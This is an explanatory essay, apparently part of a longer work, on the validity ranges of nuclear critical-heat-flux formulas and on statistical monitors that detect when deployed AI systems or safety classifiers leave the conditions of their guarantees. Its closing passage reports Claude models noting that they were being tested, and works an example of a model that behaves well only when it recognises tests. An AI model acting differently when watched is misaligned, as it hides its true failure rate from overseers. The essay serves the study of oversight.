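In the early 1990s, Westinghouse was designing the AP600 reactor and planned to use a formula named WRB-2, which had a limit of 1.17 and covered local flows from 0.9 to 3.7 million pounds per hour per square foot. But in simulations of two accidents, one in which all the coolant pumps lose power and one in which a pump jams, the flow past the hottest rods fell to between 0.6 and 0.7, below the formula's range.

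Westinghouse commissioned tests at Columbia University rather than rely on the number WRB-2 would still have produced. The tests ran from July 1993 to February 1994 and covered flows from about 0.5 to 1.05. One test bundle had 25 heated rods, and the other had an unheated tube in place of the central rod.

Olson and colleagues report that WRB-2 predicted too high a critical heat flux at these flows, which makes a rod appear safer than it is. They do not publish the size of the error. Suppose the predictions were 15 percent too high on average, with a scatter of 0.07 in the measured-to-predicted ratio. A rod at the limit of 1.17 would then have about a 40 percent chance of a boiling crisis instead of at most 5 percent.

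The error depended strongly on flow and slightly on pressure, so Westinghouse multiplied the prediction by a factor that depends on both. It published a separate range for the adjusted formula, with flows from 0.48 to 1.04 and pressures from 1,503 to 2,430 psia. In AP600 analyses, Westinghouse now uses the original WRB-2 only for flows of 1.0 or more, although it had previously been valid down to 0.9.

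The adjusted formula needed its own 95/95 limit. Each bundle had provided 58 data points, and Westinghouse used only those from the bundle with the unheated tube because they gave the higher limit. This was cautious, but Westinghouse had also used the same tests to fit the correction factor. Errors tend to be smaller on data used for fitting than on new data, so keeping a few tests out of the fit would have made the limit more convincing. Westinghouse withheld the factor and the new limit as trade secrets, so outsiders cannot check the calculation, although they can see where the formula applies.

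Westinghouse had time for such tests because the AP600 was still only a design, whereas Crater's users had no time for them during Columbia's flight. Westinghouse could also make a pessimistic assumption. In the analysis of the jammed pump, the analysts count any rod with a DNBR below the limit as failed and calculate how much radioactive material would escape.

### A separate formula for low pressure

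If a steam pipe breaks, the reactor cools quickly and its pressure can fall far below 1,750 psia, the minimum for using ABB-NV. Companies had older formulas for this accident. Joffre and colleagues explain in their 2006 submission to the NRC that one of these, W-3, was based on 1960s experiments with single tubes and ring-shaped channels. It was conservative for rod bundles but inaccurate, so its limits had to be fairly high.

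Westinghouse developed a low-pressure version of ABB-NV, called WLOP, from tests on 18 bundles. It covers pressures from 185 to 1,800 psia, flows down to 0.23 and steam shares up to 0.75, and its limit is 1.18. The range stops at 1,800 psia because the critical heat flux varied with pressure in a more complicated way over a wider range, so Westinghouse used two simple formulas with a small overlap instead of one complicated formula.

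Much of the fuel that WLOP would cover has grids with small vanes that stir the water, but Westinghouse had fitted the formula to bundles without vanes. Its tests on fuel with vanes went no lower than about 700 psia, and they showed a trend with pressure that might not continue below that. The NRC reviewers therefore asked Westinghouse to justify using WLOP for this fuel down to 185 psia.

Westinghouse first sent more data from pressurised-water reactor fuel, but these went down only to about 800 psia. It then added tests on fuel for boiling-water reactors, which operate at lower pressure. For fuel with vanes, the measured critical flux was well above WLOP's predictions at pressures as low as 360 psia. Fuel without vanes behaved consistently from about 700 psia down to 185 psia. The NRC accepted this evidence, but between 185 and 360 psia the approval for fuel with vanes depends on the inference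 that, because vanes generally improve cooling, a formula that works without them should be conservative with them.

### The NRC's goals for a domain

Kaizer and colleagues turned about 40 years of such reviews into a general safety case (NUREG/KM-0013). It starts from the claim that a model can be trusted for its intended purpose and divides this into smaller goals until each is specific enough to support with evidence. Tables rank the possible evidence from weakest to strongest. The assessor has to decide whether the model is credible, whereas NASA scores its models without a pass mark. The document appeared as a draft in March 2019 and was still listed as a draft among the NRC's publications in August 2025.

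Several goals concern the range of a formula. The first is to define its application domain, which is Kaizer and colleagues' term for the conditions in which analysts may use it. For ABB-NV, this is a box with six dimensions, one for each row of the table. Like separate limits on the length and width of foam, the box can include combinations that nobody has tested.

The next goals are to understand the expected domain, which is the set of conditions analysts expect in the plant, and to have enough data there. Data quickly become sparse in six dimensions. Dividing each of ABB-NV's six ranges into thirds gives 3⁶ = 729 cells, so even 718 evenly spread tests would leave some cells empty. It therefore makes sense to concentrate tests on the conditions that occur in normal operation and in accidents.

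**Sparse regions** need separate attention because a large total number of tests can hide them. One example is the lack of low-pressure tests on fuel with vanes. The applicant can add tests, give a physical reason why the formula should still hold, or narrow the range.

**Non-conservative subregions** are parts of the range where the formula tends to overestimate the critical heat flux. Suppose that 475 of 500 tests have an average ratio of 1.00, but the 25 tests that combine low flow with a high share of steam average 0.93. If the scatter is 0.07 in both groups and the DNBR limit is 1.14, about 19 of the 475 tests and 6 of the 25 will fall below the required ratio of 0.877. The chance of a crisis at the limit is therefore over 20 percent in the subregion, even though the rate across all 500 tests is 5 percent, which looks acceptable.

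To look for such problems in WLOP, Westinghouse plotted the ratio against one quantity at a time and marked the limit on each plot. NRC staff examined the plots, saw trends in some of them, and accepted Westinghouse's explanations. Such a plot can hide a subregion defined by two quantities together. In the example, a plot against flow would mix the 25 bad points with all the other low-flow tests.

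The last goal in this group is to restrict the model to its application domain. A simulation that calculates 1,728 predictions at each of 1,000 time steps gives the formula about 1.7 million sets of inputs, too many for a person to check by hand. The computer program has to check every set, and the company needs evidence that it does. When an input is out of range, the program can stop, switch to a formula approved for those conditions, or count the rod as failed, but it must not simply return the formula's answer.

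Rules about how companies use the program are a second barrier. The NRC's approval of WLOP requires companies to justify their choice of formula and limit for each plant, and any application that departs from the approved report gets its own review. Mistakes can still happen, and Kaizer and colleagues' list of relevant documents includes a 2014 NRC notice about safety-limit calculations whose inputs were inconsistent with the approved values.

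Other goals cover conditions that do not appear in a range table. One is that analysts use the same computer program that was used in the validation, and another concerns conditions that change quickly. Testers hold conditions steady before each small increase in power, but in an accident the flow may fall within seconds. All six quantities can stay in range while changing at a rate nobody has tested.

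The NRC used these goals to review two formulas from NuScale (2018), a company that designs small reactors. The review has separate headings for the application domain, the expected domain, data density, sparse regions, the restriction to the domain and non-conservative subregions. The NRC approved the formulas for NuScale's reactor, subject to conditions.

### Why a range table works for boiling

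Published ranges are useful because a few quantities account for most of the variation in critical heat flux. Groeneveld explains in a 2019 data report for the NRC that pressure, flow and steam share are enough for a sufficiently long tube of a given diameter. Fuel bundles need a few more quantities to describe their shape. Engineers can measure all of these or calculate them from measurements, so they can tell whether a planned use is inside the range.

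They can also produce the failure in a laboratory, safely and repeatedly. Groeneveld compiled over 25,000 measurements for tubes from 62 data sets. When European laboratories tested nominally identical tubes around 1970, their results generally agreed within 10 percent, apart from two outliers that the organisers later disqualified.

A quantity missing from the table can still affect the critical heat flux. Groeneveld reports that dissolved gas reduced it by up to 30 percent in some Russian experiments, and that unstable flow can also reduce it considerably. Experimenters found these effects by varying one factor at a time, and they found that other factors, such as tube material and ordinary surface roughness, usually make little difference. The short list of inputs therefore comes from experiments, although nobody has a complete theory of the boiling crisis and there are over 500 formulas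 for water-cooled tubes alone.

A subcommittee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers is trying to write a similar framework for machine-learned models. *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited* lists the variety of uses for these models as the first difficulty. A narrow model that predicts the temperature of a pump from five sensor readings could have a range table much like ABB-NV's. For a language model, nobody has found a short list of measurable quantities that determines whether its answer will be safe, so its developer would not know which quantities to list in the table.

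## Detecting that a running system has left the conditions of its guarantee

A reactor formula comes with a table of the ranges in which it holds, so a computer can check at every time step whether the formula still applies. Most AI systems have no such table. Their operators can still monitor inputs and outcomes, but some assumptions can fail without changing either. This section's table sorts a few assumptions from earlier cases by what an operator could notice if each one failed.

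| Assumption | Guarantee that needs it | What an operator could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts come from the same source as the certification examples | PAC-Bayes certificate for a safety judge | Unusual inputs, perhaps before any harm |
| The correct labels for those prompts have not changed | The same certificate | Mistakes, once someone labels new examples |
| The agent does not save its errors for critical answers | Debate safety case | Nothing until a critical answer is wrong |
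| Nobody has found a faster attack on the underlying problem | Security of an encryption scheme | Perhaps nothing ever, since an eavesdropper can keep quiet |

A few conditions can be checked without statistics. For example, the judge's certificate lapses if the developer updates the monitored model, and comparing version numbers will reveal the update. But a test at the end of training, such as measuring how much a wide network's kernel has changed, cannot detect later inputs that fall outside the guarantee's conditions.

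### Range and distance checks in many dimensions

The simplest monitor stores the smallest and largest past value of each input quantity and flags any input outside these ranges. This works well for a few quantities. With 1,000 past inputs from a fixed source, the next value of one quantity has a 2 in 1,001 chance of being a new minimum or maximum. The monitor therefore flags about 2 percent of ordinary inputs if there are ten independent quantities, and 86 percent if there are 1,000. Wider ranges reduce the false alarms but admit more untested combinations, such as the long, thin piece of foam that would have passed every check on Crater's inputs.

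A stricter monitor could accept only inputs in the *convex hull* of the past data, which is the set of all weighted averages of past inputs. But *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that in high dimensions almost every new input is outside the hull. It cites a theorem about points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the chance that a new point is inside the hull goes to 0 if there are fewer than 2^(d/2)/d past points, and to 1 if there are more. This threshold is about 50 points for d = 20 and 11 trillion for d = 100. These numbers are rough guides, since the theorem holds only in the limit of large d. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, so the threshold at that dimension would be far larger.

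Compressing the images helps little unless the compression is extreme. Balestriero and colleagues used a trained network to turn each ImageNet picture into 512 numbers. When they kept only 10 of these numbers, 90 percent of the test images were inside the hull of the training images. The share fell to 26 percent with 20 numbers and to 1 percent with 30.

In high dimensions, new points tend to land near the edge of the region they are drawn from, where past points rarely surround them, because most of the region's volume is close to its boundary. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also gives this geometric reason. For example, the outermost 1 percent of a ball's radius contains 3 percent of the volume in three dimensions and 99 percent in 500.

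Leaving the hull is also poor evidence of failure. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that every CIFAR-10 test image is outside the hull of the training images, though not by much. Yet the ResNet18 in the PAC-Bayes comparison got only 5.8 percent of its test images wrong. An alarm based on the hull would sound for every image, so the operator couldn't use it to detect failures.

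Measuring the distance from typical inputs has the opposite weakness, because normal variation in the other quantities can hide a serious fault in one. Suppose an input consists of 10,000 independent sensor readings, each with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance from the average input is then about 10,000, with a standard deviation of 141. If one sensor gets stuck at five standard deviations above its average, the squared distance rises by only about 24. The fault would be obvious to anyone looking at that sensor alone, but they would have to know which sensor to look at.

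Many monitors reduce each input to a single score, such as a classifier's uncertainty about it, and look for a change in the scores over many inputs.

### Betting that the data have changed

Observations are *exchangeable* if every order of them is equally likely, as it is for i.i.d. data. A *conformal test martingale* is a running bet against this hypothesis. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, describe the standard version:

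1. The monitor starts with an imaginary stake of 1.
2. Before each observation, it chooses a bet ε, using only what it has already seen.
3. It then calculates p, the share of all scores so far that are at least as large as the new one, breaking ties at random. If the data are exchangeable, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
4. It multiplies the stake by 1 + ε(p − 0.5).

If the data are exchangeable, this factor averages 1 whatever the bet, so no strategy can expect to make money. Suppose many monitors each start with a stake of 1 and stop betting if it reaches 100. Their average stake cannot exceed 1, so at most 1 percent of them can ever reach 100. Setting the alarm at 100 therefore limits the chance of a false alarm to 1 percent over the system's whole life, however long. This bound is finite and has no unknown constants, but it covers only false alarms. How quickly the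 monitor detects a real change depends on the change and the betting strategy.

If a change makes the natural logarithm of the stake grow by 0.01 per observation, an alarm with a threshold of 100 takes about 460 observations to sound, because the logarithm of 100 is 4.6. A good bet achieves roughly this growth when the average p falls from 0.50 to 0.46. If the same change raises the system's failure rate to 5 percent, the system will fail about 23 times before the alarm sounds. An operator who accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm can lower the threshold to 20 and wait about 300 observations. Reducing that chance to one in a million increases the wait to about 1,380 observations.

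The delay can be much longer if the change comes late. A bet that gains 0.01 per observation after this change loses about 0.01 per observation before it. A monitor that made this bet through 1,000 observations before the change would need about 1,000 more after it to recover its losses. The new scores also join the pool used for comparison and soon look ordinary. A fixed reference sample prevents this, but the monitor must then allow for errors in the sample.

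*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) reduces the losses by dividing the stake among many bettors, one starting at each observation. Each keeps its share in cash until its turn. After 8,000 quiet observations, the next bettor has only about a millionth of the original stake, so it must multiply its money by about 19 million to bring the total to 20 times the original stake. At a growth of 0.01 per observation, that takes about 1,670 observations, ignoring the time needed to learn which way to bet. A single constant bet could need about 8,000 observations just to recover its earlier losses.

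Liu and colleagues prove that if a monitor limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, its worst-case detection delay must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the quiet period. An operator who can tolerate occasional false alarms may prefer to fix the average time between them, because the delay then need not grow with the quiet period.

### Recent tests

Liu and colleagues tested their method on an image classifier, using the classifier's uncertainty as the score. They gave the classifier clean ImageNet photographs followed by badly corrupted ones, with 1,000 reference images and a false-alarm limit of 5 percent. When the corruption began after 8,000 clean photographs, their method took a median of 51 images to detect it, compared with 245 for an earlier method with a fixed reference sample.

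Distribution shift is harder to detect with a small reference sample. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, derived the exact probability of each rank the next score could take among the reference scores, given the earlier ranks. The monitor can then bet without the safety deduction that the earlier method makes for errors in the sample. With 20 reference images from CIFAR-10, it detected 80 percent of severe corruptions within 28 images, while the earlier method did not reach 80 percent within 5,000.

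The most relevant test for AI safety is in Leong (2026), *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*. Leong monitored four classifiers that label prompts as safe or unsafe, among them Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each stream of prompts began with 500 harmless ones, followed by 300 of a different kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or jailbreaks. The monitor compared the distribution of the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference distribution and raised an alarm if the two differed too much.

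In 86.8 percent of 800 runs, the alarm came after the change and a matching stream of harmless prompts caused no alarm. The average delay was about 40 prompts with the shorter window. False-alarm rates ranged from 2 percent for one classifier to 9.5 percent for another. These rates were measured on short streams and are not guaranteed for longer ones. Leong points out that most of the new prompts were harmful and the earlier ones were not. The monitor therefore detected a change in the mix of prompts, which is easier than detecting that a classifier has become less accurate.

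Real traffic is more varied than the streams in this test. In a separate experiment with one classifier, Leong calibrated the monitor on one source of harmless prompts and then added creative writing, code and long conversations. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3 to 23.4 percent. Recalibrating on the mixed traffic brought it down to 2.6 percent. Without recalibration, an operator may get so many false alarms that staff start to ignore them.

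A change that affects only a few inputs takes longer to detect. In Leong's simulations, the window method detected 80 percent of changes only when at least 20 percent of the prompts were of the new kind. A method that accumulates small deviations detected the same share when 4 percent were new, but it took about 930 prompts, about 37 of them new. Its false-alarm rate on mixed traffic is unclear because two runs of the same experiment contradicted each other.

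An operator using Liu and colleagues' method could say, "If new images keep coming from the same source as our 1,000 reference images, the chance that this monitor ever raises an alarm is at most 9.75 percent." That figure combines a 5 percent limit on false alarms with an assumed 5 percent chance that the reference images are too unrepresentative for the method. The operator could not conclude from a lack of alarms that the source is unchanged.

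### Changes that only outcomes reveal

A monitor that checks only a model's inputs can raise alarms about harmless changes and miss the most harmful ones. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the hospital starts treating more young adults, the inputs change, but the predictions may improve because sepsis risk is lower and less variable in this group. If a new microbe makes sepsis more common in children, their records may look the same as before while the predictions become wrong.

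WATCH, the monitoring system that Prinster and colleagues propose, runs two tests, one on the inputs alone and one on the model's errors, which requires the correct answers. When the inputs change, WATCH gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones and raises an alarm only if the errors still look unusual. If the errors change but the inputs do not, the relation between inputs and correct answers has probably changed.

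In one test on medical-expenditure data, a change in the inputs made the model's 90 percent prediction intervals contain the true value more than 90 percent of the time. The standard bet still raised an alarm, while WATCH adapted to the change and did not. Adapting weakens the guarantee, because the limit on false alarms then holds only if the estimated weights are also accurate. An alarm could mean either that the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed or that the weights are inaccurate.

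Detecting changes in the relation itself took an average of 115 to 192 labelled observations, depending on which of three datasets was used, with false alarms limited to 1 percent. Methods that tracked the rate of wrong predictions directly took 475 to 813. If a hospital's experts can establish the correct answer for 20 patients a week, collecting even 115 labelled observations takes almost six weeks.

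When failures are very rare, we can't rely on waiting for them to detect that a system has left the conditions of its guarantee. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites a target for aircraft of one failure in a billion flight hours. It defines a system's remaining risk as its average failure rate over the situations it will meet, so the risk can change when those situations change, even if the system stays the same.

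Suppose an automated car fails on one in 10 million trips in dry weather and one in 100,000 in snow. If 1 percent of trips are in snow, the overall rate is about 2 in 10 million. If a hard winter raises that share to 20 percent, the overall rate rises about tenfold. A fleet that makes 1,000 trips a day would still wait over a year, on average, for a failure at the higher rate. But an operator who logs the weather would notice the snow within days and could recalculate the risk.

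### The operational design domain of an automated car

In SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, a system's *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work. The ODD can specify types of road, speeds, weather and times of day, much like the range table of a reactor formula. An automated motorway pilot might have an ODD of divided roads, daylight and no heavy rain.

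The standard also describes who must act when a car is about to leave its ODD. At Level 3, the system must notice this and ask a person to take over in time. At Level 4, the system itself must be able to bring the car to a *minimal risk condition*, for example by stopping in a safe place. J3016 classifies systems but does not approve them, so these duties define what a manufacturer claims when it calls a car Level 3 or Level 4.

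The fallback determines how early the warning must come. If a driver needs ten seconds to take over at 30 metres per second, the system must detect the end of its operational design domain (ODD) at least 300 metres ahead. Statistical monitors are poorly suited to this. Consecutive video frames resemble each other, so they are not exchangeable, and a monitor that tests for exchangeability could raise an alarm on an ordinary road. Using only widely spaced frames would reduce the problem but lengthen the delay. These monitors are better suited to detecting slow changes across a fleet, such as ageing cameras, while maps and rain sensors can check the ODD on each trip.

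Those checks depend on the sensors. If fog hides a stopped lorry and the software interprets the image as an empty road in clear weather, it will still classify the car as inside its ODD. Designers should therefore state how good the sensing has to be, but *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) found that researchers seldom do. The paper collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on cyber-physical systems, which are software-controlled machines such as cars and robots. Only 8.5 percent of the labels it gave these assumptions concerned sensing or perception, compared with 53.8 percent for modelling, even though safety was the most common guarantee.

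One paper in the survey guarantees safety if at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing, which a simple counter can check while the machine runs. Li and colleagues caution that they may have counted some assumptions about sensing under their broad modelling label, and that authors may have left others out for lack of space. Their figures describe research papers, so engineers may state more assumptions in the documents for an actual product.

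The position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operational design domain (ODD) for agents built on language models. It would cover physical surroundings, sensors, access rights, privacy rules and the time of day. Before the agent acts, software would estimate the state of the world and check whether that state is inside the ODD. In the paper's example, a care robot has to visit three rooms. The software cancels one visit because of a clinical procedure and limits the robot's speed in a dim corridor. If conditions leave the ODD, the software restricts the plan or hands control to a person.

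This works for rooms and corridors because designers can list the relevant conditions. Bensalem and colleagues recognise that conditions may drift away from those used to certify the ODD, and leave this as an open problem. For a chatbot that answers any question, defining the conditions is harder than detecting when they no longer hold. Its developer could at least decide in advance what an alarm will trigger, such as human review of every answer or a return to an older model.

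### What monitoring cannot rule out

No detector can recognise every unfamiliar source of data by checking inputs one at a time. A usable detector must accept most familiar inputs, say 95 percent of them. A new source that produces only these accepted inputs will never trigger it, however different the mix, and they could all be inputs that the system gets wrong. Better training cannot remove this limit, so any guarantee that a detector will work must include an assumption about which changes can occur.

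Sequential tests can catch some changes of this kind because they monitor the mix, but only if the change affects the score in a way the test bets on. Kuang and Xia simulated scores whose spread increased by half while their average stayed the same. After 1,000 observations, the monitors that bet on scores becoming generally higher or lower had almost never raised an alarm. A monitor that bet on scores moving away from the middle detected the change almost every time. Splitting the stake between the two bets covers both cases with little loss of sensitivity, but both bets could miss other changes.

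Kuang and Xia also prove that a small reference sample limits detection however long the monitor runs. Even if the monitor collects enough data to learn everything about the new source, the sample remains its only evidence about the old one. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution and shift by half a standard deviation. If a monitor has 20 reference scores and must keep false alarms below 5 percent for every possible source, its chance of ever detecting the shift is at most 72 percent. With 100 reference scores, that upper bound is above 99.9 percent. A developer who wants to detect subtle changes therefore has to save enough reference data before deployment.

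A more serious problem arises if the system behaves differently in tests. In October 2026, UK AISI reported that newer Claude models misbehaved less than an earlier one in a replayed cybersecurity test, but that their outputs more often included statements that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real use.

Suppose a model fails in 1 percent of real uses, but recognises 99 percent of tests as tests and never fails those. It would fail about one test in 10,000, so it would have a 90 percent chance of passing all 1,000 tests. If it passes, the developer would report an upper limit of 0.3 percent on the failure rate, less than a third of the true figure.

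If a model can tell tests from real use, the inputs must differ in some way, so a monitor could in principle detect the difference too. But the monitor's score would have to capture the clue the model uses, and the developer may not know what that is. Testing on a random sample of real requests removes many clues, but it doesn't help with rare, dangerous situations, such as an opportunity to sabotage research, because developers have to stage those.
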